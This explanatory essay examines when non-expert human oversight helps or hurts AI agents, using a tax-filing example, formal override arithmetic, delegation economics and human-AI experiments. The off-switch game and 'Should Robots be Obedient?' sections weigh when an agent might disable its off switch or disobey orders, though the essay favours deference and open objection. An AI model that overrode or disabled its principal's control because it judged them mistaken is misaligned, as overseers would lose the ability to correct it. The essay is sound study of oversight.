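# How non-expert oversight can worsen an AI agent's performance

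## What non-expert oversight is and how it can do harm

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with some freedom over how. Non-expert oversight means that someone who has less expertise in a task than the agent doing it can still inspect the work, give instructions, stop the agent or change the result. This gap in expertise is common because people mostly delegate tasks they cannot do well or have no time for. They also keep the final say, usually for good reason, since agents make mistakes and some are serious. But the power to correct an agent's mistakes also allows a person to overrule its correct decisions, and someone who knows little about the task may have trouble telling whether they are fixing an error or introducing one.

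Tax filing is a convenient example because most of the answers are right or wrong and many people now try using AI for it. In an Adobe poll cited in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% the year before. Suppose a woman runs a picture-framing business from a spare room at home and reports its profit on her personal tax return. She gives an agent her bank statements, invoices and last year's return, and asks it to prepare this year's. TaxGPT (2026), which sells such an agent to accounting firms, says the agent collects the source documents, opens tax software in a web browser, enters the figures, runs the software's diagnostics and flags whatever needs human judgment. A second agent then checks the return against the documents, and an accountant signs off. The framer has no accountant, so she reads the return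 herself, changes what she thinks is wrong, and signs it.

### Principal, agent and overseer

The framer is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from the law. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the American Restatement of Agency, under which a principal agrees that an agent may act for her "subject to the principal's right of control". They doubt that rules for human agents carry over directly to software, which does not respond to penalties as an employee would. But an owner would still want control over a software agent. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a business hands its sales to an agent, which sells the product for half its value.

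An overseer is anyone who may inspect, instruct, stop or overrule the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and notes that with AI agents this job tends to fall to the user. The user is then both the overseer and the principal, the person whose goals the agent serves. These roles can also belong to different people. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who delegates to a wealth manager, who in turn instructs and supervises an AI system. The money and the goals belong to the client, so the client is harmed if the manager interferes badly.

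The expertise gap is the difference between what the agent knows about a task and what the overseer knows about it. It depends on the task, so someone can be an expert in one task and a non-expert in another. The framer knows far more than the agent about frames, customers and what the spare room is for. An experienced programmer can be a non-expert too. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. They also say that good approval requires judging each decision as an expert in the task would, and a non-expert overseer by definition cannot do that.

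This gap can exist even when the agent is not very good. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 test returns with known correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of the returns entirely right from the taxpayer's data and the official instructions, and 66% when it could also search the web. That still leaves errors in about a third of the returns, but the framer may not be able to fix them, since she may do much worse than 66% herself.

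Economists have studied how a principal delegates to a better-informed agent since the 1970s, mostly out of concern that the agent will exploit what the principal cannot see. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that even when both parties have identical incentives, unequal information can lead the agent to inadvertently do something the principal does not want. Non-expert oversight adds the risk that an agent is working faithfully towards the principal's goal, and knows better how to reach it, but the principal's control may steer it away from that goal.

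### Three routes to harm

In the simplest case, the overseer overrides a sound decision. The agent claims a deduction for the spare room, which the framer uses only for the business. She has a vague memory that home-office deductions are only for employees of large companies, so she deletes the correct deduction and pays $400 more in tax than she needs to. An override like this is worthwhile only when the overseer is more likely than the agent to be right about the point in dispute.

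Harm can also start before the agent has decided anything, with an inappropriate instruction, which is one that leads the agent away from what the principal wants if the agent follows it. Suppose the framer writes at the outset that every deposit in the business account counts as income. The instruction sounds cautious, but the deposits include a $12,000 bank loan and $3,000 she moved from her savings. Neither is income, so following the instruction inflates her profit by $15,000. No figure on the return will look wrong to her, because each one follows from what she said.

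The damage an instruction does depends partly on whether the agent objects to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because it tends to please the user and is biased towards following instructions. The paper borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. It describes this zone as wide for current AI systems, which comply with requests that don't trigger a safety filter. The framer's instruction about deposits wouldn't trigger one, so the agent would probably follow it, whereas a human bookkeeper might have phoned her to check.

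An unsuited procedure is a standing rule or prescribed method that does not fit the task or the agent. For example, the framer might tell the agent to copy last year's worksheet and change only the numbers. For 2024, most filers could deduct at most $10,000 in state and local taxes; for 2025, Congress raised the limit to $40,000, with a reduction at high incomes. If she itemises her deductions and paid $14,000 in these taxes, the old worksheet costs her $4,000 of deductions. This route is hard to notice partly because the rule may have worked in every earlier year.

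Han and colleagues' results suggest how much a prescribed method can matter, though they did not study overseers. A framer who forbids web searches, perhaps to keep her finances private, would be imposing the condition in which GPT-6 fell from 66% to 38%. The researchers also had the models translate the tax forms into a computer program that calculated the returns, and compared ways of repairing the program. One let the model revise the program using feedback from running it. The other, their own method, directed the model only to the cells of the form that had come out wrong. This cell-by-cell method raised the older GPT-5.5 from 37.5% to 95% but lowered Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, from 95% to 85%. The drop for Opus amounts to only four or five test returns, so it is weak evidence on its own, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 also did worse under the cell-by-cell method. Even specialists,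 then, can prescribe a procedure that suits one agent and hampers another, and a layperson has less knowledge to guide the choice.

### What to compare

Degradation means that the result under oversight is worse, by the principal's own goals, than the agent-alone baseline, which is the result the agent would have reached on the same tasks without the overseer. It is easy to use a different baseline by accident.

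Suppose 100 business owners have 100 tax returns to file. The owners get 20 right working alone, and the agent alone gets 66 right. When the owners oversee the agent, they fix 6 of its 34 wrong returns but spoil 22 of its 66 right ones, which leaves 50 right. (Only the 66 has any basis in a test; the other figures are invented.) The supervised agent looks like a success compared with the owners working alone, because it gets 30 more returns right, but it gets 16 fewer right than the agent alone. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to use the agent, and the second for deciding whether to interfere with it.

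Comparing an AI agent with a fully human service helps people decide whom to hire. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), for example, describes a taxpayer choosing between a cheap AI preparer and a more expensive professional. This comparison can't isolate the effect of oversight, because human accountants also have clients who send them instructions and argue about deductions.

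The most complete test compares the human alone, the agent alone and the two together. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair does better than either alone, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this in terms of the errors made by the human, the agent and the pair. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) ran such a test on stock-ordering decisions. In every condition, a conventional algorithm recommended an order, and then a person, a language model, or a language model followed by a person made the decision. The pair scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the better of the other two, which scored 0.484. A human with the final say can therefore improve the results, so degradation has to be shown case by case.

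The agent-alone baseline is also complicated because the agent lacks facts that somebody has to tell it, such as whether the framer's children do their homework in the spare room. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which a person steering the agent got better results than full autonomy, including one study that found a gain both with real people and with simulated users (language models playing the human). It also observes that oversight lets people bring in their own context and preferences. Some of the benefit in such studies may therefore come from the facts people supply and not from their corrections. To avoid crediting oversight for information the framer could have provided at the start, a fair baseline would give the agent the same facts and let it ask for missing ones, but remove the instructions and overrides.

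Baselines also go out of date. When the tax-software company Column Tax introduced the benchmark in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the best model computed fewer than a third of the returns correctly. Corrections from an owner that helped a 2025 agent could easily hurt a better one. The benchmark also supplies complete inputs, whereas real filing starts with unsorted receipts, so the 66% score doesn't predict how an agent would do on the framer's return. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* reports a New York Times test of four chatbots on eight fictional tax situations. Even when given all the forms, the chatbots missed the correct refund or bill by more than $2,000 on average.

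### Ends and means

We have assumed so far that there is a correct return and that the framer wants it. She often does, but she might delete the home-office deduction knowing that she qualifies, because she would rather pay $400 than run any added risk of a letter from the tax authority. A benchmark would mark that return wrong, though it may be the better one by her own goals.

Lawyers have long had to draw this line. Under the model rule in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about objectives and must consult the client about means. According to a comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the client has ultimate authority over the purposes of the work, within the limits of the law, and clients normally defer to the lawyer's special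 knowledge of how to pursue them. Under that legal limit, the framer's authority over ends would not include leaving out cash sales.

The division suits AI agents fairly well. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues for a similar one, in which agents should leave priorities and commitments to the user but can work within an approved mandate without step-by-step intervention. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want a human to specify values when success is a matter of preference, as in logo design.

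In practice, the distinction is not always clear. A legal commentary, *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, points out that a client may prefer to give up a particular means even at the risk of losing an objective, and that the lawyer cannot find this out without asking. The framer may have banned web searches because she is mistaken about accuracy, or because she is willing to give up some accuracy for privacy. A rough test is whether she would stand by the decision after learning what the agent knows. If she deleted the deduction because she thought it was only for employees, one sentence of explanation would change her mind, and the override was an error about means. If she deleted it because she dislikes audits, the explanation would not change her preference. Only she can judge how much she minds audits, but she could still be wrong about how much the deduction raises the chance of one.

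People may also value taking part for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that participants' views on delegation reflected trust, financial benefit, and the value they placed on doing an activity themselves. A lower task score is therefore evidence of degradation only if the score measures what the principal cares about. But not every bad override reflects a hidden preference. For example, most people who overpay their taxes do so by mistake.

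### The opposite failure

Over-reliance is accepting the agent's output when it is wrong. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, describes a case in which an AI tool wrongly told someone that cryptocurrency income below $3,000 did not need reporting, and the client got into trouble with the tax authority. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a controlled setting, where 36 participants supervised a coding agent. They often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. Novices approve most of what agents do, so passivity may be a more common fault than meddling.

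*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Overriding an agent's sound decision is a form of under-reliance. Inappropriate instructions and unsuitable procedures fit these definitions less well, because they shape the agent's work before there is any advice to accept or reject. A study that counts only acceptances and rejections will therefore miss them.

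Whether it is worse to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one depends on what happens after a rejection. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer does little harm, because she falls back on her training and her supervisors. If she accepts a wrong one, she may give the wrong dose. This argument is persuasive when the fallback is decent, but the framer who deletes a valid deduction has no established standard to fall back on and puts her own guess on the tax return.

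One overseer can make both errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured them in the same quiz teams. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and were misled by the AI in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Strong teams tended towards the first error and weak teams towards the second. The framer could make both on a single page. She might strike out a valid home-office deduction because she has heard of such deductions and has an opinion about them, then leave in a line where the agent misread a form because she has never heard of that item. Her approval rate would still look reasonable despite both errors.

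## Formal models of when an intervention helps or harms

Whether an overseer's changes help on balance depends partly on simple arithmetic, and four numbers are enough to explain why the same person can improve a weak agent's performance and worsen a strong one's. Economists and computer scientists have added complications, such as agents with their own aims and people who misjudge what serves their goals.

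### Override arithmetic

Suppose an agent makes many decisions of the same kind, each right or wrong, and gets a share *a* of them right. The overseer catches a share *h* of its errors. She repairs a share *c* of the errors she catches, because it is easier to notice that a figure looks wrong than to find the right one. She also spoils a share *f* of the agent's correct decisions. Her overrides then change the share of right decisions by

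(1 − *a*)*hc* − *af*

where (1 − *a*)*hc* counts the errors she repairs and *af* the correct decisions she spoils. If she catches half the errors and repairs 60% of those, she puts right 30% of all errors. Over 1,000 decisions, that works out as follows:

| Agent's accuracy | Errors | Errors repaired | Correct decisions | Largest share she can spoil without net harm | Net change if she spoils 5% |
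|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 120 | 600 | 20% | +90 |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 900 | 3.3% | −15 |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 990 | 0.3% | about −47 |

When the agent is 60% accurate, she can spoil up to one correct decision in five without lowering overall accuracy. At 99%, the limit is about one in 330. This limit equals *hc* multiplied by (1 − *a*)/*a*, the ratio of wrong decisions to right ones. As the agent improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil, so she must be more selective. If she spoils 5% of correct decisions throughout, she helps the agent at 60% accuracy and harms it at 99%, even though she is no worse at the job.

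The hundred business owners repaired 6 tax returns and spoiled 22, far more than the 6 they could have spoiled before their changes did more harm than good.

The formula does not include the overseer's own accuracy. Someone who would prepare a tax return badly can still help if she changes only the few lines she knows about. The picture framer knows that the $12,000 deposit was a loan. If she corrects only that line, *f* is close to zero and almost any repair is a gain. The damage comes from changing things she only half understands.

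The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If an uncorrected error does 100 times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the limit at 99% accuracy rises from 0.3% to about 30%. So a person can have good reason to keep a veto over a very reliable agent when its rare failures are disastrous. She still has to be able to recognise those failures, since the whole benefit of the veto depends on *h*.

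It also treats *h*, *c* and *f* as fixed, but in practice they probably change as the agent improves. The remaining errors may be subtler, which would lower *h*. The overseer may also come to trust the agent and leave more of its work alone, which would lower both *h* and *f*. The net effect can't be worked out by arithmetic alone, but experiments with people have measured some of these changes.

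Instructions and procedures need a different calculation because they change the agent's accuracy, *a*. Suppose a poor instruction lowers *a* from 90% to 80%. Even if the overseer then corrects 30% of the errors and never spoils a correct decision, accuracy rises by only 6 percentage points to 86%, which is below the 90% the agent would have reached with no instruction or review.

### What the overseer cannot tell apart

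To keep *f* low, an overseer has to distinguish cases where the agent is right from those where it is wrong. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who lacks the information to do so. She decides whether to hand each decision to the agent, and she doesn't review what it does with the ones she hands over. She sees only some features of each case, and the agent sees others. Cases that look the same to her form a category, which she has to hand over or keep as a whole. She chooses by comparing the agent's average performance in the category with her own.

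Greenwood and colleagues point out that categories can cause both over-delegation and under-delegation, because one category can mix tasks the agent does well with tasks it does badly. For example, the framer might put every question about her spare room into a category called "home office". Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent gets 95% of the simple questions right and 40% of the awkward ones, while she gets 60% of both. If 70% of the questions are simple, the agent averages 78.5%, so she hands them all over, even the awkward ones she would have answered better. If only 30% are simple, the agent averages 56.5%, so she keeps them all and gets 60%, although she could have reached 70.5% by giving the agent just the simple ones, had she been able to tell them apart.

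Even so, the human in this model never does worse on average than the agent alone, because she knows the agent's average accuracy in each category and keeps a category only when she can beat it. She can do worse if her estimate of that accuracy is wrong. If the framer believes the agent gets half of the home-office questions right when it gets 78.5%, she will keep them and score 60%, which is 18.5 percentage points lower than the agent would have scored. A non-expert may easily make this mistake, since judging how often the agent is right takes some grasp of the subject.

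Greenwood and colleagues also show that the most accurate agent on its own is not always the best one to delegate to. For example, if customers never use a flight-booking agent for business trips, the company that builds it would do better to tune it for personal travel, even if it then handles business trips worse. They prove that an agent designed around people's delegation habits can be an arbitrarily better teammate than the best standalone agent, though finding the ideal design is computationally hard in general.

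### An agent with a bias

In the models so far, the agent wants what the principal wants and fails only by making mistakes. The economics of delegation mostly concerns an agent who knows more than the principal but has slightly different preferences. That difference gives the principal a reason to keep control, however competent the agent is.

The framer has to decide how much to set aside for this quarter's tax. As far as she knows, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. We rescale that range to run from 0 to 1 and measure her loss as the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Her best guess is the middle, $5,000. According to MIT OpenCourseWare teaching material on this kind of model, her expected loss equals the variance that remains after she hears from the agent. If she hears nothing, her expected loss is the variance of a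 uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The agent knows the right amount exactly but, out of caution, always sets aside *b* too much. If she delegates, she loses *b*² every time. Delegation therefore beats an uninformed guess when *b*² is less than 1/12, or *b* is below about 0.29. In dollars, she should let the agent decide unless it overshoots by more than about $2,900.

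This comparison ignores that the principal could also ask the agent for advice and then decide for herself. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that she does better to hand over control than to take advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

In the tax example, relying on advice can be worse for the framer than letting the agent decide. Let *b* be 0.1, so that the agent prefers to set aside $1,000 too much. If she takes its number at face value, it gets the amount it prefers. If she marks the number down by $1,000, the agent has a reason to add another $1,000, and this continues until she can learn nothing from exact figures. The most that the agent can credibly convey is whether the right amount is below or above $3,000, and she then sets aside $1,500 or $6,500, respectively. Her average loss is 0.031,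 about three times the 0.01 she would lose by letting the agent decide or by taking its advice at face value. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) builds a model of financial advisers around uncertainty about how far a client sees through slanted advice.

The framer can do slightly better than full delegation by setting a limit in advance. If she tells the agent never to set aside more than $9,000, her loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. To choose that limit, she needs to know which way the agent is biased and by how much, but not this quarter's tax. A non-expert can therefore sometimes improve results by limiting an agent in advance, even though she would worsen them by changing its individual decisions.

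Economists disagree more about vetoes. Dessein concludes that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this. In its model, a veto beats delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if low-quality proposals are likely enough and the veto leads the agent to drop those he would otherwise carry out. A veto can therefore be worth having even if the principal rarely uses it, as long as the agent anticipates it.

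Any systematic gap between what an AI agent aims at and what its principal wants is a bias in this sense, even if the agent isn't selfish. The tendency to please that Tomašev and colleagues describe is one example. If there is no gap, *b* is zero and a principal who keeps control bears the full loss from her ignorance. The models are less helpful for finding out which case she is in. Dessein's result depends on how the conflict of interest compares with her uncertainty, and a user who has just installed an agent may have only a rough idea of either. The argument about inflated advice also assumes that the agent anticipates how its principal will read its messages and adjusts them to get its way. That is reasonable for a salesman on commission, but it is less clear how well it describes an agent preparing a tax return.

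### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors may have formal authority over a merger while the managers who understand the figures have real authority.

In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project worth carrying out. Each can put effort into investigating, and each investigation reveals either everything about the projects or nothing. If the principal learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If she learns nothing, she approves the agent's proposal, which gives the agent real authority even though she keeps formal authority. She does this because at least one possible project is bad enough that she would never pick blindly.

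This model is of limited use for understanding non-experts because its principal overrules the agent only when she has perfect information. She never spoils a good decision by mistake, so *f* in the override formula is always zero. The harm we are concerned with comes from a partly informed principal, who knows enough to have an opinion but not enough for it to be a good one. Aghion and Tirole don't model this principal, but she should do roughly what their uninformed principal does, which is to approve what she can't judge.

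In their model, interference does harm by weakening the agent's motivation to investigate. The agent gets a private benefit when his favourite project goes ahead, but investigating takes effort. The more often he expects the principal to overrule him, the less he gains from investigating, so he does less of it. A principal may therefore gain from being too busy to interfere.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the mechanism is Aghion and Tirole's. Suppose an agent working alone finds a good project 90% of the time, and the projects he picks are worth on average 80% as much to the principal as her own favourite. He then delivers 0.72 of the maximum. Now suppose she investigates too, and learns the facts one time in five. If his effort stays the same, the result rises to 0.776, because she picks the best project when she is informed and loses nothing when she isn't. But if he cuts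 his effort by a fifth, because a fifth of his work is now wasted, he finds a good project only 72% of the time and the result falls to 0.661, entirely because of his reduced effort.

That part of the theory assumes human motivation, so applying it to AI agents requires evidence. A tax agent has no career prospects or free evenings at stake when the framer overrules it. The same goes for the finding that a subordinate may withhold information to keep his boss dependent on him, and for the argument that a firm can pay people less if it lets them make decisions they care about. If an AI agent works just as hard whatever happens to its proposals, a well-informed principal can interfere without reducing its initiative, and the only argument against interfering is that she might be wrong.

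The parts about information are less affected by the change. An overseer with too many decisions to check will still approve most of them without reading them. Aghion and Tirole also predict that principals will keep the decisions they already know well from experience. For the framer, these would include judging which customers are still likely to pay their unpaid bills.

They also distinguish their setting from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes an agent behave better. A non-expert can do this kind of checking. Without knowing any tax law, the framer can find out whether an agent has sent her bank details to a stranger, but she may not be able to tell which of two accounting methods suits her business.

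Another arrangement in the paper, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, would make an overseer more selective. The agent starts work without asking for approval, and the principal can review the work afterwards and stop it, but only at a substantial cost. She therefore steps in only when the loss from not doing so is large. A user could approximate this by letting an agent's decisions stand by default and making them slightly laborious to reverse. This works only if the user can recognise a large loss, because the extra effort doesn't improve her judgement about which decisions to reverse.

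### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a capable agent has reason to let a person stop it, and shows that this depends on how good the person's judgement is. In the game, a robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

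If the human knows what the action is worth and chooses rationally, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting, because she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting freely yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, which is 4 on average. A perfect overseer stops the bad action every time and raises the average to 8. An overseer who errs at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, lets the good one through with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. The result is

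8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

which equals 4 when *e* is one third. An overseer who is wrong a fifth of the time raises the average to 5.6. One who tosses a coin lowers it to 2. Above an error rate of one third, the robot's principal would be better off if nobody could stop it.

This is the override formula again, but with unequal losses of 10 for blocking a good action and 20 for allowing a bad one. An overseer who approves everything yields 4, the same as no overseer, so the harm comes entirely from blocking good actions. As before, the better the agent, the more accurate the overseer must be to avoid doing harm. If the action were good with probability 0.98, acting freely would yield 9.4, and oversight would hurt once the overseer erred more than about 4% of the time.

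Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a kind of imperfect human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the same example, such a person might block 27% of the good actions but allow only 12% of the bad ones, for an average of about 5.4. This seems to describe someone who understands the matter but is sometimes careless. A non-expert's mistakes are less likely to become rarer as the stakes rise. The framer may be as confused about a $12,000 loan as about a $20 receipt, however hard she thinks about it.

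The robot generally gains more by waiting the less certain it is about what the human wants and the more closely her choices track what is good for her. The paper illustrates the opposite case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and a toddler would struggle to understand any fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch.

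Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original analysis treats the human as an irrational player and calculates the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about how beliefs and mistakes are distributed. They rework the game to remove those assumptions. Both versions still assume that the human knows what the action is worth and the robot does not, which matters more for non-expert oversight. On a point of tax law, such as the home-office deduction, the reverse is probably true. The error rate *e* can represent the human's ignorance, but not where her mistakes come from or whether a sentence of explanation would prevent them.

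### When the agent should defer anyway

An agent that did this calculation itself would disable its off switch whenever it estimated the overseer's error rate to be above one third. That would be safe only if the agent's estimates were right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system will be hard to correct if it is overconfident about the value of its actions and ineffective if it is underconfident.

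Suppose the overseer errs 40% of the time, and the agent believes its action is good with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5. The agent expects to gain 4 by acting and 3.2 by deferring, so it acts. In fact, acting loses 5 on average and deferring loses only 1, so even a poor judge would prevent most of the loss. With these payoffs, deferring would still be better than acting if the overseer were wrong 60% of the time.

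*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models both sides of this argument. A human gives a robot a series of orders. The robot cannot observe her preferences, which are weights on the features of each possible action, and she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best by her own preferences. An obedient robot does whatever she orders. The alternative robot treats each order as evidence about her preferences, estimates the weights, and takes the action that is best for her under that estimate.

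The paper proves that if a robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot that infers what she wants from her orders does at least as well on average, at every step, as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if she never makes a mistake. The gain comes entirely from disobedience, since a robot that always follows orders can do no better than the person giving them. The robot can eventually gain more when the human is more error-prone, but this takes longer because erratic orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

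The result reverses when the robot's model is missing relevant features. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features to represent everything the human cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always followed orders. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robots more obedient than necessary, but the robots still reached the maximum gain in the end.

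The framer's dislike of audits is a missing feature of this kind. An agent that considers only the tax bill will take her deletion of a valid deduction for a mistake and may restore it. It could make the same error every year with growing confidence, because its model can explain her behaviour only as incompetence.

The paper offers a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing something. With one common method of estimating preferences, a robot should nearly always follow a person's first order, because some set of preferences would make sense of it. The robot can therefore obey for an initial period, ten orders in the experiment, and check how often it would have followed each order had that order come first. If it would not nearly always have done so, its model probably lacks something that matters to the person, and it should keep obeying. This check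 improved the results of robots with missing features and did not lower the final results of robots with none missing. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

This is a good argument for deference when a disagreement might be about goals, but a weaker one when it is plainly about facts, such as whether a bank loan is income. Even then, the agent has better options than quiet disobedience. In the off-switch game, the agent can propose an action but not argue for it, and in Milli and colleagues' model it can only obey or disobey. A real agent can point out that loans aren't income and ask whether she still wants to count this one. A clear objection lowers her error rate and leaves the decision with her.

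An agent's duty to defer also doesn't settle how much a principal should interfere. The agent can be right to accept every override even if the framer would be better off making fewer of them. She can leave the tax questions to the agent and keep the off switch. This gives her most of the benefit of the agent's knowledge, and the agent doesn't have to judge when she is incompetent.

### The masking problem

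To make that decision well, she needs to know how good the agent is on its own, and she can't learn that from the finished work. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*. Once an overseer has corrected an agent's output, the results reflect both the agent and the overseer, so anyone who judges the agent by those results will misjudge it. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher who tests the theory mostly in simulations, but the basic point depends little on the theory.

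In Azevedo's worked example, 66.7% of an agent's outputs are correct before review. A reviewer catches and repairs 70% of the errors, which raises the figure to 90%. Dividing the corrected figure by the original gives a masking index of 1.35, so the agent looks 35% more competent than it does on its uncorrected work. A manager who sees only the 90% might give the agent more freedom and less review, and quality would then fall towards 66.7%.

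The size of this index depends on how old evidence is counted. Azevedo lets old evidence fade and, in this example, counts faded evidence as no support for the agent. The agent's true accuracy is 80%, and this cautious rule alone lowers its record to 66.7%. Calculated from the true accuracy, the index would be about 1.18, so the results would still make the agent look better than it is, but by about half as much.

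A more serious limitation is that the formula counts the errors the reviewer corrects but not the correct outputs she spoils, so in the model review can never make the work worse. Azevedo calculates that if an agent is right 55% of the time and the reviewer repairs 65% of the errors she sees, the reviewer must review at least 85% of the outputs to reach a target of 80%. But if she also spoils one in ten of the correct outputs she reviews, even reviewing everything raises accuracy only to about 79%, short of the target.

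With spoiling included, masking can also hide how good an agent is. Two teams might both finish with 80% of their decisions right, one because the agent gets 60% right and the overseer adds 20 points, the other because the agent gets 95% right and the overseer takes away 15. Anyone who examined only the finished work would see the same case for keeping the overseer in both teams. An overseer who damages a strong agent's work could take the poor results as proof that the agent needs watching.

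Azevedo's remedy is to record the agent's outputs before anyone corrects them and use that record to decide how much freedom to give the agent. Checking the record later against the right answers also gives every number in the override formula, including how many correct decisions the overseer changed to wrong ones. The framer would need to save the agent's first draft before she edits it and have someone who knows tax law compare the two versions. She could not measure the effect of her instructions this way, because they would already have shaped the first draft. To measure that, she would have to run the agent again on the same documents without the instructions.

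## Experiments with human overseers

In more than a hundred experiments, researchers have recorded an AI's answer before anyone changed it, as Azevedo recommends. The experiments mostly used short tasks with a known answer. Typically the AI offered an answer and a person decided whether to use it, so the results are more relevant to overrides than to instructions or procedures. Many participants were experts, which makes it easier to distinguish the effects of ignorance from mistakes that people make regardless of what they know.

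### Averages across many studies

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the models people use now. They compared each pairing of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pairing did worse (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

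Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scores an average of 2.3 points less than the better party alone. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the combination's average score would be higher than about 41% of the better party's scores, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The loss is small, but people usually combine the two hoping for a gain.

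For non-expert oversight, the average result matters less than how the results differed depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved people's performance when they were better than the AI, but adding a person degraded the AI's performance when the AI was better. The override formula predicts this pattern. An overseer who knows less than the agent will usually be in the second situation.

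*AutoAnalysis* (2026) continues this work with AI agents that search for new studies, extract the results and update the average with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it estimates the effect at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The loss may have grown as AI improved, but the two intervals overlap too much to show this. The agents may also have misread some of the studies.

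People might do better if they had more chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. People and AI together did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. Feedback combined with explanations from the AI was associated with gains over the better of the human or the AI alone, while explanations without feedback were associated with losses. The studies differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement. Even if it did, many non-experts would not benefit, because they seldom find out which of their overrides were mistakes. For example, if the framer deletes a valid deduction, the tax authority is unlikely to tell her that she has overpaid.

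### Experts with a second opinion

Even with their expertise, radiologists have trouble using an AI's opinion of an X-ray. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied what information at least 140 professional radiologists could see when they assessed a case. The radiologists' performance did not improve on average when they saw the AI's prediction, but it did improve when they saw contextual information about the patient, which the AI did not have.

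The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both were based partly on the same evidence.

Here is an example of the second mistake, using invented numbers. Suppose a patient has a 50% probability of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, which raises the probability to 75%. The AI also reports three-to-one evidence of disease. If the AI has picked up something else in the image, the combined evidence is nine to one, and the probability rises to 90%. If it is responding to the same shadow, its report adds no evidence, and the probability is still 75%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will overestimate the probability as 90%.

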